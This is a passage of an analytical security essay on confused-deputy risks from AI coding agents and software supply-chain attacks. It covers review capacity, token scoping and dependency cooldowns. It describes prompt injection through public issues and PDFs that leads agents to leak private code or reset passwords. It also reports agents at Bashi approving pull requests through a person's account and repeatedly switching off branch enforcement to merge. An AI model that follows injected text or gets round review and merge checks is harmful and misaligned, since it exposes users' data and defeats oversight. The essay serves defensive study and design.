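Agents often reach other services through tool servers, programs that offer functions such as searching a database or reading an issue. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The tool server may hold the login token for a service, so the agent can use the service without seeing the token.

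An agent can misuse a token's access even if the token itself is protected from being copied into a public comment. Suppose a developer connects an agent to a GitHub tool server whose token can read both public and private repositories. The developer then asks the agent to look at a public issue where a stranger has written instructions. The agent may follow them by requesting private code from the server and publishing it. Nakibly and Babo mention an earlier demonstration that leaked private repositories through a public issue in this way.

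Both the agent and the tool server act as deputies here. GitHub receives a valid token, and the server receives a normal request from the user's agent. Neither the token nor the request shows that the choice of repository came from a stranger. A token that could read only the public repository would have prevented the leak.

The attack can also come from the tool server. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) notes that agents pass documents, messages and database records to third-party tools that keep running alongside them. Many systems check a digital signature to confirm who published a tool. As with package provenance, a valid signature does not show that the code is safe, because a publisher's own release can contain a back door.

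Restricting a tool's network access only partly helps. A calendar tool, for example, has to contact the calendar service, and malicious code inside the tool could hide stolen data in an otherwise normal request to that service. The tool could also store data from one call and send it out during a later one. A defence that examines each call separately may miss this because it accounts only for the data the tool received in that call.

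Tools also influence the agent through their descriptions. Li and colleagues looked at skills, short instruction files that teach an agent to do a particular task. Seven of the 12 agents they studied placed the names and descriptions of skills at the highest level of trust. In those agents, the name or description of a downloaded skill can therefore outrank the user's request.

The results that tools return can also mislead an agent. Choi, Kim and colleagues found in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) that agents can mistake an outsider's text for a trustworthy record, such as the name of a comment's author or the result of an earlier check, even when defences stop them from treating that text as an instruction.

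## Changes that arrive faster than people review them

Many of the defences described so far depend on a person checking something before a deputy acts. A maintainer reads a stranger's pull request, a second engineer approves a deployment, or a developer allows an agent to run a command. These checks restrain the deputy only when the person actually examines what they are approving. AI agents increase the number of code changes, package installs and permission requests much faster than reviewers gain time to review them. Even if agents write code as safely as people do, a growing share of their code can get through unexamined.

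### A model of review capacity

Suppose a project receives *a* changes a day and its reviewers have time for *r* of them. A share *q* of the changes is harmful, and a reviewer who examines a harmful change catches it with probability *c*. If the project merges everything that nobody stops, the expected number of harmful changes merged per day is

*a* · *q* · (1 − *c* · min(1, *r*/*a*)).

The term min(1, *r*/*a*) is the share of changes that get a review, which can't exceed one.

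In this example, *r* = 20, *q* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.8. With 20 changes a day, the reviewers examine everything, and an average of 0.004 harmful changes are merged a day, or about one every 250 days. With 200 changes a day, they examine a tenth, and the average rises to 0.184, or one every five or six days. This is a 46-fold increase, with a factor of 10 from the higher volume and a factor of 4.6 from the loss of coverage.

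These numbers are illustrative, and the assumptions matter more than the exact values. The table fixes the rate at 200 changes a day and varies one other assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Harmful merges per day | Compared with 20 changes a day |
|---|---|---|
| People review 20, and the project merges the rest unreviewed | 0.184 | 46 times |
| People review 20, which include half of the harmful changes | 0.12 | 30 times |
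| People somehow review all 200 equally well | 0.04 | 10 times |
| The number of harmful changes stays at 0.02 a day | 0.0184 | 4.6 times |
| The project merges only what people have reviewed | 0.004 | No change |

The last row shows the most important assumption. A project that makes unreviewed changes wait is as safe as before, but its queue grows by 180 changes a day, and someone will soon suggest relaxing the rule. Reviewers may also relax it without saying so, by spending a tenth of the usual time on each of the 200 changes. If their catch rate falls in proportion, to 0.08, the result is again 0.184, even though every change now has a recorded approval.

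The fourth row is probably more accurate for malicious pull requests, since an attacker doesn't send ten times as many just because a project got busier. The 46-fold figure fits risks that grow with the agents' own work, such as prompt injection, which can happen in any session that reads untrusted text, and poisoned packages, which any install can bring in.

### How quickly agents add changes and installs

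Anthropic is an extreme case because it both makes coding agents and uses them heavily. Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to its October filing for a stock-market listing (Montoro, 2026, *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*). The filing also reports that the average daily amount of code per engineer in the third quarter of 2026 was more than 45 times the average for all of 2024 (Europa Press, 2026, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*). The Decoder put the previous quarter's figure at eight times the 2024 level.

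Montoro points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution or specify how much of the code reaches production without human edits. The model also needs the number of changes, which the amount of code doesn't give. Anthropic (2026) reported an average of about 2,500 merged changes a day in May and over 30,000 a day as of September. The September figure may be closer to a record than to an average. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, describes the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on the 9th. Even 17,000 is almost seven times the May average, and no company's pool of reviewers grows that much in four months.

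Growth elsewhere can be much slower. Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day* reports that the software company's merges on its busiest weekdays roughly doubled with AI. The company says it did not lower its standards. If its reviewers could still handle only 30 changes a day, the model above would give almost eight times as many harmful merges. Honeycomb's experience suggests that a company can change the model's other terms too, but this is the company's own account of its success.

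Packages are harder to count. The security vendor Bloom estimates that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a developer's machine, compared with 70 on a typical company machine. Adebayo reports that these counts exclude each package's dependencies. Bloom also gives a figure of two to three direct installs a day on developers' machines, or 60 to 90 a month, which doesn't fit well with the estimate of 350. The figures come from a contributed article about Bloom, which sells protection against this risk, so they are best treated as rough.

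Even the lower figures leave little time for human review. Spending ten minutes on each package would take almost 12 hours a month for 70 packages and 58 hours for 350. Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages that the SlugFest flaw had exposed, but it did so with an automatic check rather than human review.

### What happens to agents' pull requests

The model assumes that projects merge changes nobody has reviewed. Public data from GitHub suggest that this happens often, though not always.

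*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 50.2 per cent of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9 per cent of people's. People's pull requests were also more likely to get a long discussion relative to the size of the change.

Other data make the gap look smaller. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared the two kinds of pull request within the same repositories and found that agents' changes got a review slightly more often, in 71 per cent of cases. But AI tools wrote many of those reviews.

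| Who reviewed it, among reviewed pull requests | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI tools | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| People only | 8.1% | 25.2% |

By these figures, a person left a recorded review on about 30 per cent of all the agents' pull requests. People took part in slightly fewer reviews of agents' work than of other people's. About a quarter of their comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an agent, compared with under 2 per cent of their comments on other people's pull requests.

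These figures are lower bounds on human attention, because a maintainer can read a change and merge it without writing anything. They also depend on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions* notes that a developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result can be seen either as an independent reviewer of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Independent review has become more common if the developer counts as a reviewer, and much rarer if they count as an author. For confused-deputy problems, it seems safer to count them as an author, because they may have pointed the agent at the same poisoned document and be inclined to accept the same explanation.

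*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that 127 of 281 pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers were merged (45.2 per cent), compared with 68.4 per cent of those with comments only from people. The paper concludes that human involvement improves outcomes, but the gap may also arise because people comment on the changes they already want and ignore the rest. The data don't show how many of the 127 merged pull requests a person had read.

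*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merge faster on average than people's. One explanation it offers is that agents' changes are narrower and so easier to assess. Less careful review would also speed up merging, but four of the five agents in the study received more comments on average than people did, which is evidence against that explanation.

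Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, analysed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes were the strongest predictors of whether one was merged, for people and agents alike. Judging a change by its submitter is a sensible way to save time, but it helps an intruder using a trusted contributor's account or an outsider who has misled that contributor's agent.

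None of these studies measures how many harmful changes got through. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) does not use reverted changes as a main outcome, because projects also revert code for reasons other than defects. The model's *q* and *c* therefore remain guesses, and the evidence supports only the claim about coverage.

### Approvals through a person's account

A project can also require a review for every merge and still not know whether a person did the review. Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, had this problem when it was preparing for a security audit. *Who Approved This?*, by its technical lead, Manji (2026), examines the 786 pull requests that the company merged between July and October and links 657 of them to AI agents.

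From 3 October, GitHub let a change into the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required test had passed. All 263 merges in that period, excluding those from a bot that updates dependencies, met both conditions. For 71 of them, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried signs of an agent's work, so it may have been merged without any person writing or reviewing it, even though GitHub's record showed two people.

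Some of these approvals passed on Manji's decision, and others were the agent's own. Manji kept no record of which were which. The agents were doing what Manji had set them up to do, so this was not a confused-deputy attack. But if an outsider's text had misled the approving agent, GitHub would still have counted its approval.

The same account could also change the rules. Before 3 October, during an emergency security fix, agents repeatedly switched off enforcement, made a single merge, then switched it back on. On 1 October, a merge script read the wrong status and recorded four changes as having passed their tests, when three had failed and the fourth had not been tested before the merge. Two weeks later, an agent merged seven pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the tests on the final version started only after the merge. The rule did not cover those branches,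 and the combined change got a fresh approval and a test before it reached the main branch.

In Bashi's figures, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to almost 22 after the company began enforcing reviews, but merges per week also rose, from 45 to 129. Manji warns against reading much into this, because the company changed its tests and its merging process in the same weeks. The figures also come from a single small company, as described by the person who ran the agents.

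### Permission requests

Agents on a developer's machine often ask for permission before they run a command or read a file. The developer has to review each request, and a busy agent can make hundreds of them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked about seven types of action. Sixty-four per cent said they often approved at least one type without close review. By type, the share ranged from 21 per cent for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36 per cent for connecting to the internet or to outside tools. An agent following instructions from a stranger's text may need both of these permissions to steal a password.

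Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not much more careful about granting permissions. Of these developers, 61 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

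Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, against 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests that still needed approval.

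*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that 47.7 per cent of its respondents believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was "no way" to go through them all. The sample came from LinkedIn and a paid survey platform, so the percentage may not hold for developers in general, and people may misjudge their own habits.

That paper also cites a finding that users of Claude Code approve 93 per cent of its requests. This number is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, though it gets quoted as a sign of it. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve 99.9 per cent. The survey answers are better evidence because they concern whether people looked.

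User review may not be enough to prevent harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a project's set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

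In the model, automatic approval reduces *r* and an uninformative request reduces *c*. Asking for approval more often increases neither, and probably reduces *r* further.

### Smaller changes and AI reviewers

There are two good replies to the claim that volume overwhelms review. The first is that agents can make changes smaller. If an agent splits one large change into ten, *a* rises tenfold but the amount of new code stays the same, so *q* should fall and the total number of harmful changes need not rise. Reviewers may also do better with smaller changes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55 per cent of developers found large changes or changes across several files difficult to review.

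Agents don't always work this way. About half of the same developers had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked for, and 65 per cent had noticed their code becoming more complex, bloated or hard to maintain. Small changes can also be unsafe. In the GHAPPIER case, the attacker needed three lines to make every push start a release.

The second reply is that agents can review code as well as write it. They don't get tired, and a project can run as many as it can pay for. They do find real flaws. In the GitInject tests, Claude found the planted security flaw when no malicious instruction file told it to ignore it. At Bashi, one engineer has agents read each change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and decides. The engineer reads much of most changes but not every line.

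The division of labour makes sense because it saves human time for what the agents missed. Both Bashi engineers said their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data. One engineer found that a test that had passed in CI failed in three of five runs on a laptop.

In this model, an AI reviewer that examined all 200 changes and caught half of the harmful ones that people missed would reduce the result from 0.184 to 0.092, still 23 times the original 0.004. Returning to the original level would require catching about 98 per cent of them. The reviewer would also have to make different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code, which is doubtful if both use the same AI model and read the same misleading text.

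Adding agents doesn't reliably produce more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single Claude agent with a team of nine on the same programming tasks. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The agents had to balance the share of cases caught against the cost of treatment, and could not meet both targets.

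With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7, but 5 points or less with two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. These results made it hard to predict a team's behaviour from the strength of its model.

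The researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix the harm when they did notice. These three differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, although the link was weaker for the news task. Each coder had stayed within its own assignment, which is usually desirable.

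Srinivasan and colleagues then added review by giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having the coders review one another, or having the manager review everyone. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable approach was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished program, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. But on the news task with Claude Opus 4.6, this closed only part of the gap.

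The study used only Claude models and had no attacker, and its failures were bad trade-offs between safety and cost. It is still relevant to toolchains, where harm often comes from the interaction of parts that look reasonable separately. TanStack's size measurement, shared cache and release workflow were all ordinary, and a reviewer assigned to only one of them could easily have approved it.

Giving one agent responsibility for the whole pipeline would be a fairly easy improvement, but the authority that role carried in this experiment is a problem. An agent that reads every incoming change and can edit any file is a very attractive target for a confused-deputy attack. A project could limit the agent's authority to blocking merges. It is uncertain whether that would work as well, because the reviewers in the experiment could also hold up work they disliked, and they did not reliably help.

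## Narrower credentials, release approvals and delays

Projects that cannot review every change can still limit what a misled program can do. They can also hold back releases and installs until someone has time to notice a bad one. Several companies hit in May 2026 already had some of these protections, and Grafana Labs also responded on the first day.

### Grafana Labs' missed credential

Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that malicious code ran on Grafana's self-hosted runners, machines the company operates itself, at 19:21 UTC on 11 May. npm had received the first bad TanStack version at 19:20:39, so the code was running within 80 seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that Grafana's CI system had installed the package automatically.

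The malware copied credentials from the runners. Grafana detected it the same day and replaced all but one of them.

At 07:21 on 14 May, 60 hours after the theft, an attacker used the grafana-delivery-bot account to commit malicious code. The attackers began copying repositories at 13:28. They published a ransom demand at 20:57 on 15 May, and Grafana's security team learned of it at 08:30 the next morning, 43 hours after the copying began. Grafana refused to pay, citing the FBI's position that paying guarantees nothing and encourages more crime.

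A job's own GitHub token expires when the job finishes, so the missed credential must have been longer-lived. After an earlier incident, Grafana Labs had said it now used short-lived tokens and separate vaults for its secrets, but it evidently hadn't replaced all its long-lived credentials.

During the clean-up, Grafana suspended all its GitHub applications (the automated accounts that act on its repositories) and froze non-critical code and deployment changes on 18 May. It lifted the freeze on the first repositories on 26 May. Staff audited 280 GitHub applications, scanned 1,200 repositories for tampering and completed 1,500 security-focused reviews of pull requests, plus another 2,300 reviews in a single critical repository.

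Grafana says the attackers downloaded its code but did not alter it. That is hard to reconcile with its own timeline, which records a malicious commit and, on 17 May, the reversal of code changes made through the attackers' accounts. Mandiant, which audited the investigation, said only that it found no evidence of tampering in Grafana's public organisations or in production repositories delivered to users. The attackers probably changed other repositories, perhaps to run the malicious workflows that the timeline also mentions.

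Grafana suspended every GitHub application within three and a half hours of confirming the break-in on 16 May. Doing this on 11 May would probably have prevented the theft of the code, but it would also have halted much of the company's automation for what might have been a minor leak. Trent (2026), in *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, recommends the stricter course of assuming that an intruder has every credential the infected machine could reach, and replacing them all from a clean machine before investigating in depth. Grafana's experience supports this, because the company missed the credential by misjudging which workflows the malware had affected.

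### Token brokers and narrow scopes

Grafana kept each repository frozen until staff had fully reviewed it and moved it to a token broker, a service that holds a long-lived key and issues short-lived tokens on request. A job proves its identity to the broker, for example with an identity token from GitHub. The broker checks what the job is allowed to do and returns a token with only those rights, so the job never holds the key. If Grafana's jobs had already worked this way, a token copied on 11 May would have expired by 14 May, even though the company had overlooked it.

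The broker is also a deputy, and it has more authority than any of the jobs it serves. If its rules accept any workflow in the organisation, it has the same flaw as the loose cloud-role trust policies described above. Malicious code inside a permitted job can request a token for as long as the job runs. If the broker fails, every job that depends on it also fails.

Limiting a token's scope helps in more situations than limiting its lifetime, because it restricts a program tricked into misusing the token as well as a thief. The attackers used one credential to clone all of Grafana's repositories. A credential for a single repository would have exposed only that repository.

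GitHub's job token already has this limit, but every step in the job shares its permissions. *Granite* (Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu, 2025) describes a job in which one step lists the files a pull request changes and another posts comments. Posting requires permission to write to pull requests, so the listing step has that permission too. An attacker who took over the listing step could use that permission to approve pull requests. The researchers examined 12,915 jobs from popular repositories and classified 46.3 per cent as having more permissions than they needed.

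Maintainers can put each step in a separate job, but jobs don't share files automatically, which makes the workflow harder to write and maintain. Granite instead gives each step a stand-in token. A separate controller holds the real token and uses it only for requests that the step's policy allows. In tests on 42 overprivileged jobs, Granite removed write access from about 83 per cent of the steps that had it and slowed steps by 7.9 per cent on average. But it needs a self-hosted runner and doesn't cover stored secrets or identity tokens. It would not have stopped the malicious code at TanStack from publishing to npm.

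### Tokens that any local program can read

Running GitHub's command-line tool through a password manager avoids leaving a token where a thief can copy it. After the attack on its extension, Nx went from recommending this practice to banning direct use of the tool, according to Hsu. Developers now have an extra unlocking step, and the company has to check that they comply. The protection is weaker while the password manager is unlocked.

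Cloud machines have a similar weakness. Many have a metadata service, a local address where programs can request the machine's credentials. Trent recommends blocking this service on build machines that don't need it.

### Approving and building a release

Release approval prevents an attacker from publishing a version with only access to a repository or workflow. Nx's new rule requires a second person to approve, but npm's staged publishing does not. In its answers to users' questions, GitHub says that any maintainer with publishing access can approve a staged version, so the person who started a release may also approve it. Because approval requires a second factor, an attacker can't approve a version with only a stolen token, but can with control of a maintainer's account and second factor.

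GitHub recommends combining staged publishing with trusted publishing and approving from a trusted device. In *Staged publishing*, npm tells maintainers to review the package before approving it. Maintainers can easily reject an unplanned release like those at TanStack, but a malicious change inside a planned release is much harder to spot, and a busy maintainer may approve it out of habit. Many npm packages also have only one maintainer, who can confirm a release but cannot provide a second opinion.

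A project can also require a maintainer's approval earlier, before a workflow runs for an outsider. Isbarov and colleagues call this an effective boundary for AI reviewers but note that the review is then no longer fully automatic. Once the maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

TanStack used one job to build, test and publish its packages. Trent recommends using two jobs, one that builds and tests the package without permission to publish it, and another that only uploads the result.

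With that arrangement, the poisoned files at TanStack would have run in a job that could not publish. The tests failed, so the publishing job would not have started. More careful malware could have let the tests pass and altered the package during the build, which is another reason for release builds to avoid the shared cache. Even without the cache, a poisoned dependency can still get into the build.

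### Waiting before installing new versions

A cooldown makes the package manager or update tool ignore versions younger than a set age, which gives others time to find a malicious release and have it removed. It would have protected both Grafana and the Nx contributor from the TanStack malware.

Malicious releases are usually discovered quickly, so waiting before installing a new version, known as a dependency cooldown, can prevent an attack. The developer William Woodruff popularised the idea in November 2025 after examining ten attacks. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports that in eight of them the attackers' window of opportunity lasted less than a week. In March 2026, attackers hijacked axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million downloads a week. Datadog Security Labs' *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) estimates that a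 12-hour wait would have blocked both that attack and s1ngularity.

In the most careful measurement, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in those attacks. But all these samples include only attacks that were discovered, so they provide little evidence about malware that stays hidden for months.

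Santos-Grueiro also tested a pnpm setting that refuses a version if its publication evidence, such as provenance, is weaker than that of an earlier version. The setting flagged only 17 of the 41 releases, and the attackers could have got 15 of those past it by adding evidence. It also blocked a genuine security fix for the semver package because a maintainer had published it by hand. Waiting a day before installing a new version is simpler and would have worked better.

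How much a delay helps depends more on how soon the malware becomes noticeable than on how the attacker got in. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* warns that waiting does little against a dormant back door, sabotage by a maintainer or a compromised build system. That is too pessimistic about compromised build systems. TanStack's was compromised, and a researcher still described the attack publicly within half an hour.

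### Who installs first?

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson objects to the whole approach, arguing that people who wait rely on others to install a bad release, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited seven days, the harm might appear on the eighth. The pseudonymous writer insanitybit is also sceptical in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), conceding only that waiting is easy.

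The objection isn't decisive, because victims aren't the only people who find malware. Security companies and researchers download new packages to examine them, and they don't have to wait. Heffner reports in *patch fast let it bake* that the security company Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the unauthorised Cline release after 14 minutes. Neither detection seems to have depended on a victim's complaint.

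Paterson's argument is stronger for malware that scanners miss. If nobody runs a new version for a week, nobody will see it misbehave in real use during that week. Datadog Security Labs also expects patient attackers to delay their code until the waiting period is over. They would have to avoid detection for longer, which is harder but not impossible.

Paterson would rather have registries hold every new version in a queue before anyone can install it. Scanners could examine it there, and the registry could notify all the maintainers. The Debian Linux distribution similarly waits two to ten days before moving a package to its testing edition. A queue would protect people who had never heard of waiting periods and make a stolen publishing token less useful. It would also delay legitimate releases, and someone would have to decide which urgent ones could skip it. npm's staged publishing also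 separates uploading from release but sets no minimum wait. Among package servers, gem.coop, a community server for Ruby packages, comes closest to Paterson's proposal. It offers a version of its index that holds new packages back for 48 hours.

### Urgent security fixes

Waiting protects against a malicious new version but leaves known flaws in the old one open for longer. Most tools therefore make exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's update service, opens pull requests to update a project's dependencies. Since July 2026 it has waited three days by default, but GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) says security updates still open immediately. Nesbitt adds that Dependabot switches off the waiting rules of pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager, for those updates. npm now warns users when its waiting rule blocks a security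 fix. Hex, the package manager for the Elixir language, lifts the wait if the version in use has a published security advisory.

These exceptions apply only if someone has labelled the release as a security fix, so a fix that a maintainer releases quietly, before an advisory appears, is still delayed. Projects can exempt whole packages instead, and a few do so for cryptographic libraries that need rapid updates. A hijacked release of one of those libraries would then arrive without delay, so it is safer to exempt a single version after checking it. Cargo, Rust's package manager, has an experimental feature that does this and records the developer's choice in the project's files.

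### Adoption and gaps

*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot. Only 135 adopted its waiting period in the ten months to the end of April 2026, before it became the default. Most settings specified seven days. The reason for adoption was known for 92 repositories, 43 of which were responding to a warning from a tool that checks configuration files. None of the 135 abandoned the waiting period, although a few removed the setting temporarily when it caused technical problems.

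Another repository had written `default` instead of `default-days`, so Dependabot applied no delay. Similarly, the older pnpm version at Nx had ignored the seven-day rule.

Dependabot's wait does not cover a developer who installs a package by hand, and npm's own waiting rule is off by default. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but Santos-Grueiro found that it still allows a version less than a day old when no older one satisfies the request. This contradicts Robert, who writes that the default stops pnpm from installing anything published in the previous 24 hours. pnpm enforces the wait strictly only when the user sets it explicitly.

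The measured age can also be wrong. For GitHub actions, Dependabot measures age from the date of the underlying commit, so a version released yesterday from an old commit passes a seven-day check, according to Nesbitt.

In February 2026, Datadog reported that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. Dependabot's new default should reduce that share, but nobody seems to have measured its effect yet.

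### Blocking install scripts

A waiting period keeps a malicious version off the machine, while a block on install scripts stops it from running code during installation. The block causes little disruption for most projects. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites a finding that only 2.2 per cent of npm packages declare such scripts. Some of these packages are widely used, such as the image library sharp, and developers have to approve their scripts. GitHub recommends storing the approvals with the project, so that everyone who works on it uses the same list.

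The malware at Nx ran from a `prepare` script. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) lists `prepare` scripts among those that npm 12 blocks when a package comes from a Git repository or a local folder.

The block does not stop code that runs later, as in the Mistral and GHAPPIER attacks. Approving all future versions of a package can also create a weakness, because a hijacked version would already be approved.

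### Isolated development environments

A developer can also install and run a project inside a container or virtual machine, which has its own files and can access only what the developer shares with it. Hostile code can still run there, but it can't read logins stored elsewhere on the machine. If the Nx contributor had used an environment without a GitHub login, the script would have had no Nx token to steal.

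Such environments take time to set up and are less convenient than working directly on the laptop. Developers also tend to share more with them than the work needs. If a developer logs in to GitHub inside the container to push a change, any package there may be able to use that login. Malicious code can also change the shared project files so that it runs later, when the developer opens the project outside the container.

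Other systems confine only the risky programs. *NodeShield* (2025) restricts what each dependency of a JavaScript program can do while it runs. The paper also describes Latch, which uses AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to enforce a policy on install scripts. A policy has to allow everything a legitimate package does, so malware can still misuse whatever the package is allowed to access.

Environments should be disposable in case malware runs in them. Trent advises rebuilding an infected machine from a known clean image, because recent malware has installed fake programs and added attackers' SSH keys. Rebuilding a container is much quicker than rebuilding a laptop.

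### Defences matched to attack steps

The table is the author's own analysis of the incidents. Nobody has replayed the attacks with these defences in place.

| Defence | Attack step it removes | Where it would probably have helped | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials for one repository and one job | Using one token to reach many repositories | Grafana Labs | The intruder misuses the repository the token covers |
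| Token broker | Using a credential days after the theft | Grafana Labs | Malicious code requests a token during the job |
| No tokens in readable files | Collecting logins from a laptop | Nx contributor | The password manager is open |
| Second person's approval | Publishing a release nobody planned | TanStack, GHAPPIER | The approver doesn't look, or the attacker has a credential that bypasses approval |
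| Separate release job without a shared cache | Moving from an outsider's job to a release | TanStack, probably Cline | A poisoned dependency gets into the build |
| Waiting period | Installing a bad version before anyone reports it | Grafana Labs, Nx contributor | Someone installs by hand, or the malware stays hidden |
| Blocked install scripts | Running code during installation | Users of Cline 2.3.0 | The code runs when the program starts |
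| Isolated environment | Reaching the developer's other files and logins | Nx contributor | The developer shares a login with it |

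## Tying authority to the request

Narrower credentials limit the damage a misled program can do, but they don't stop anyone from misleading it. Suppose the price library's release job holds a credential that can publish only that package and expires after ten minutes. If an outsider has slipped files into the build, the job still publishes them, because the credential covers that package and hasn't expired.

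*Proof-of-Continuity* traces the problem to the rule that whoever holds a token may use every right it carries. A valid token therefore doesn't show that an action continues the request that led to it.

*After the identity fix*, a 2026 SC Media commentary by the engineer Nik Kale, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF. Hidden text in the file leads the agent to change a customer's email address and start a password reset. The agent's identity is genuine, its credentials are narrow and short-lived, and every tool accepts its calls, but the user asked only for a summary.

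Kale proposes that the software around the model sign a record of the user's request and the operation it calls for. Each tool would not run if its operation didn't match the record. This would stop the password reset, but it would help less if the user had asked for a new email address and the PDF supplied a false one, because the operation would still match. For risky changes, Kale recommends that the agent only prepare a draft, which a separate step must confirm. If a person does the confirming, they have to read the draft first.

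### Is prompt injection a confused-deputy problem?

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a National Cyber Security Centre post by David C, calls language models "inherently confusable" and explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for them. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field meant for data. Programmers guard against this by sending the commands and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from everything that came before. Training can make a model less likely to follow an outsider's instructions but cannot guarantee that it won't.

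David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's issue could then do only what the stranger could do.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection and the confused deputy as different violations. In a confused-deputy violation, the agent acts for a logged-in user who lacks permission for the action, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salaries. In an indirect prompt injection, the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source, such as a web page, and the resulting action doesn't serve the user's task. An outside instruction that does serve the task is acceptable, such as the oven temperature in a recipe the user asked the agent to follow.

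The choice of definition affects the remedy. Checking the employee's own permissions solves the salary case, but it doesn't protect a maintainer whose agent reads a malicious issue, because the maintainer is allowed to publish. Siu and colleagues' definition is closer to what happened at Tymshare, where the customer gave the compiler its instructions directly. But the wider usage of David C and Kale seems more useful for agents, because it directs attention to whoever chose the action, who may not be the logged-in user.

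### The case for better models and ordinary checks

Some people think fixed rules can handle the problem without any record of who asked for what. O'Reilly's *Beyond Prompt Injection* argues that software should check whether each proposed action is permitted, regardless of what led the agent to propose it. Attackers can disguise an instruction in many ways, but a program can easily check whether a payment exceeds a limit.

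Better models also help. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports tests of 27 models with injected text that presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task. Fifteen flagship models attempted the action in 18.9 per cent of trials on average, and twelve cheaper models in 60.3 per cent. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both malicious instruction files in the GitInject tests, so a perfect score in one test is limited evidence that a model will resist other attacks.

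Mellafe Zuvic, who also doesn't rely on the model, examined three agent toolkits: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are acceptable. An agent that may change a payout account can therefore change it to any account.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, compares those values with a list the operator wrote in advance. ScopeGate blocked all 29 unauthorised attempts by an AI attacker that could see the reason for each refusal. An earlier prototype accepted a payment whose amount was not a number, so even simple checks need testing.

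A check like this is probably enough for a payout account with one correct value. Writing one is much harder for a release job, which may legitimately publish almost any code, or for an agent that may need to edit any line of a program. An outsider can also get a wrong value past the check by choosing one from the permitted list, such as the wrong label for an issue.

### Passing the right together with the name

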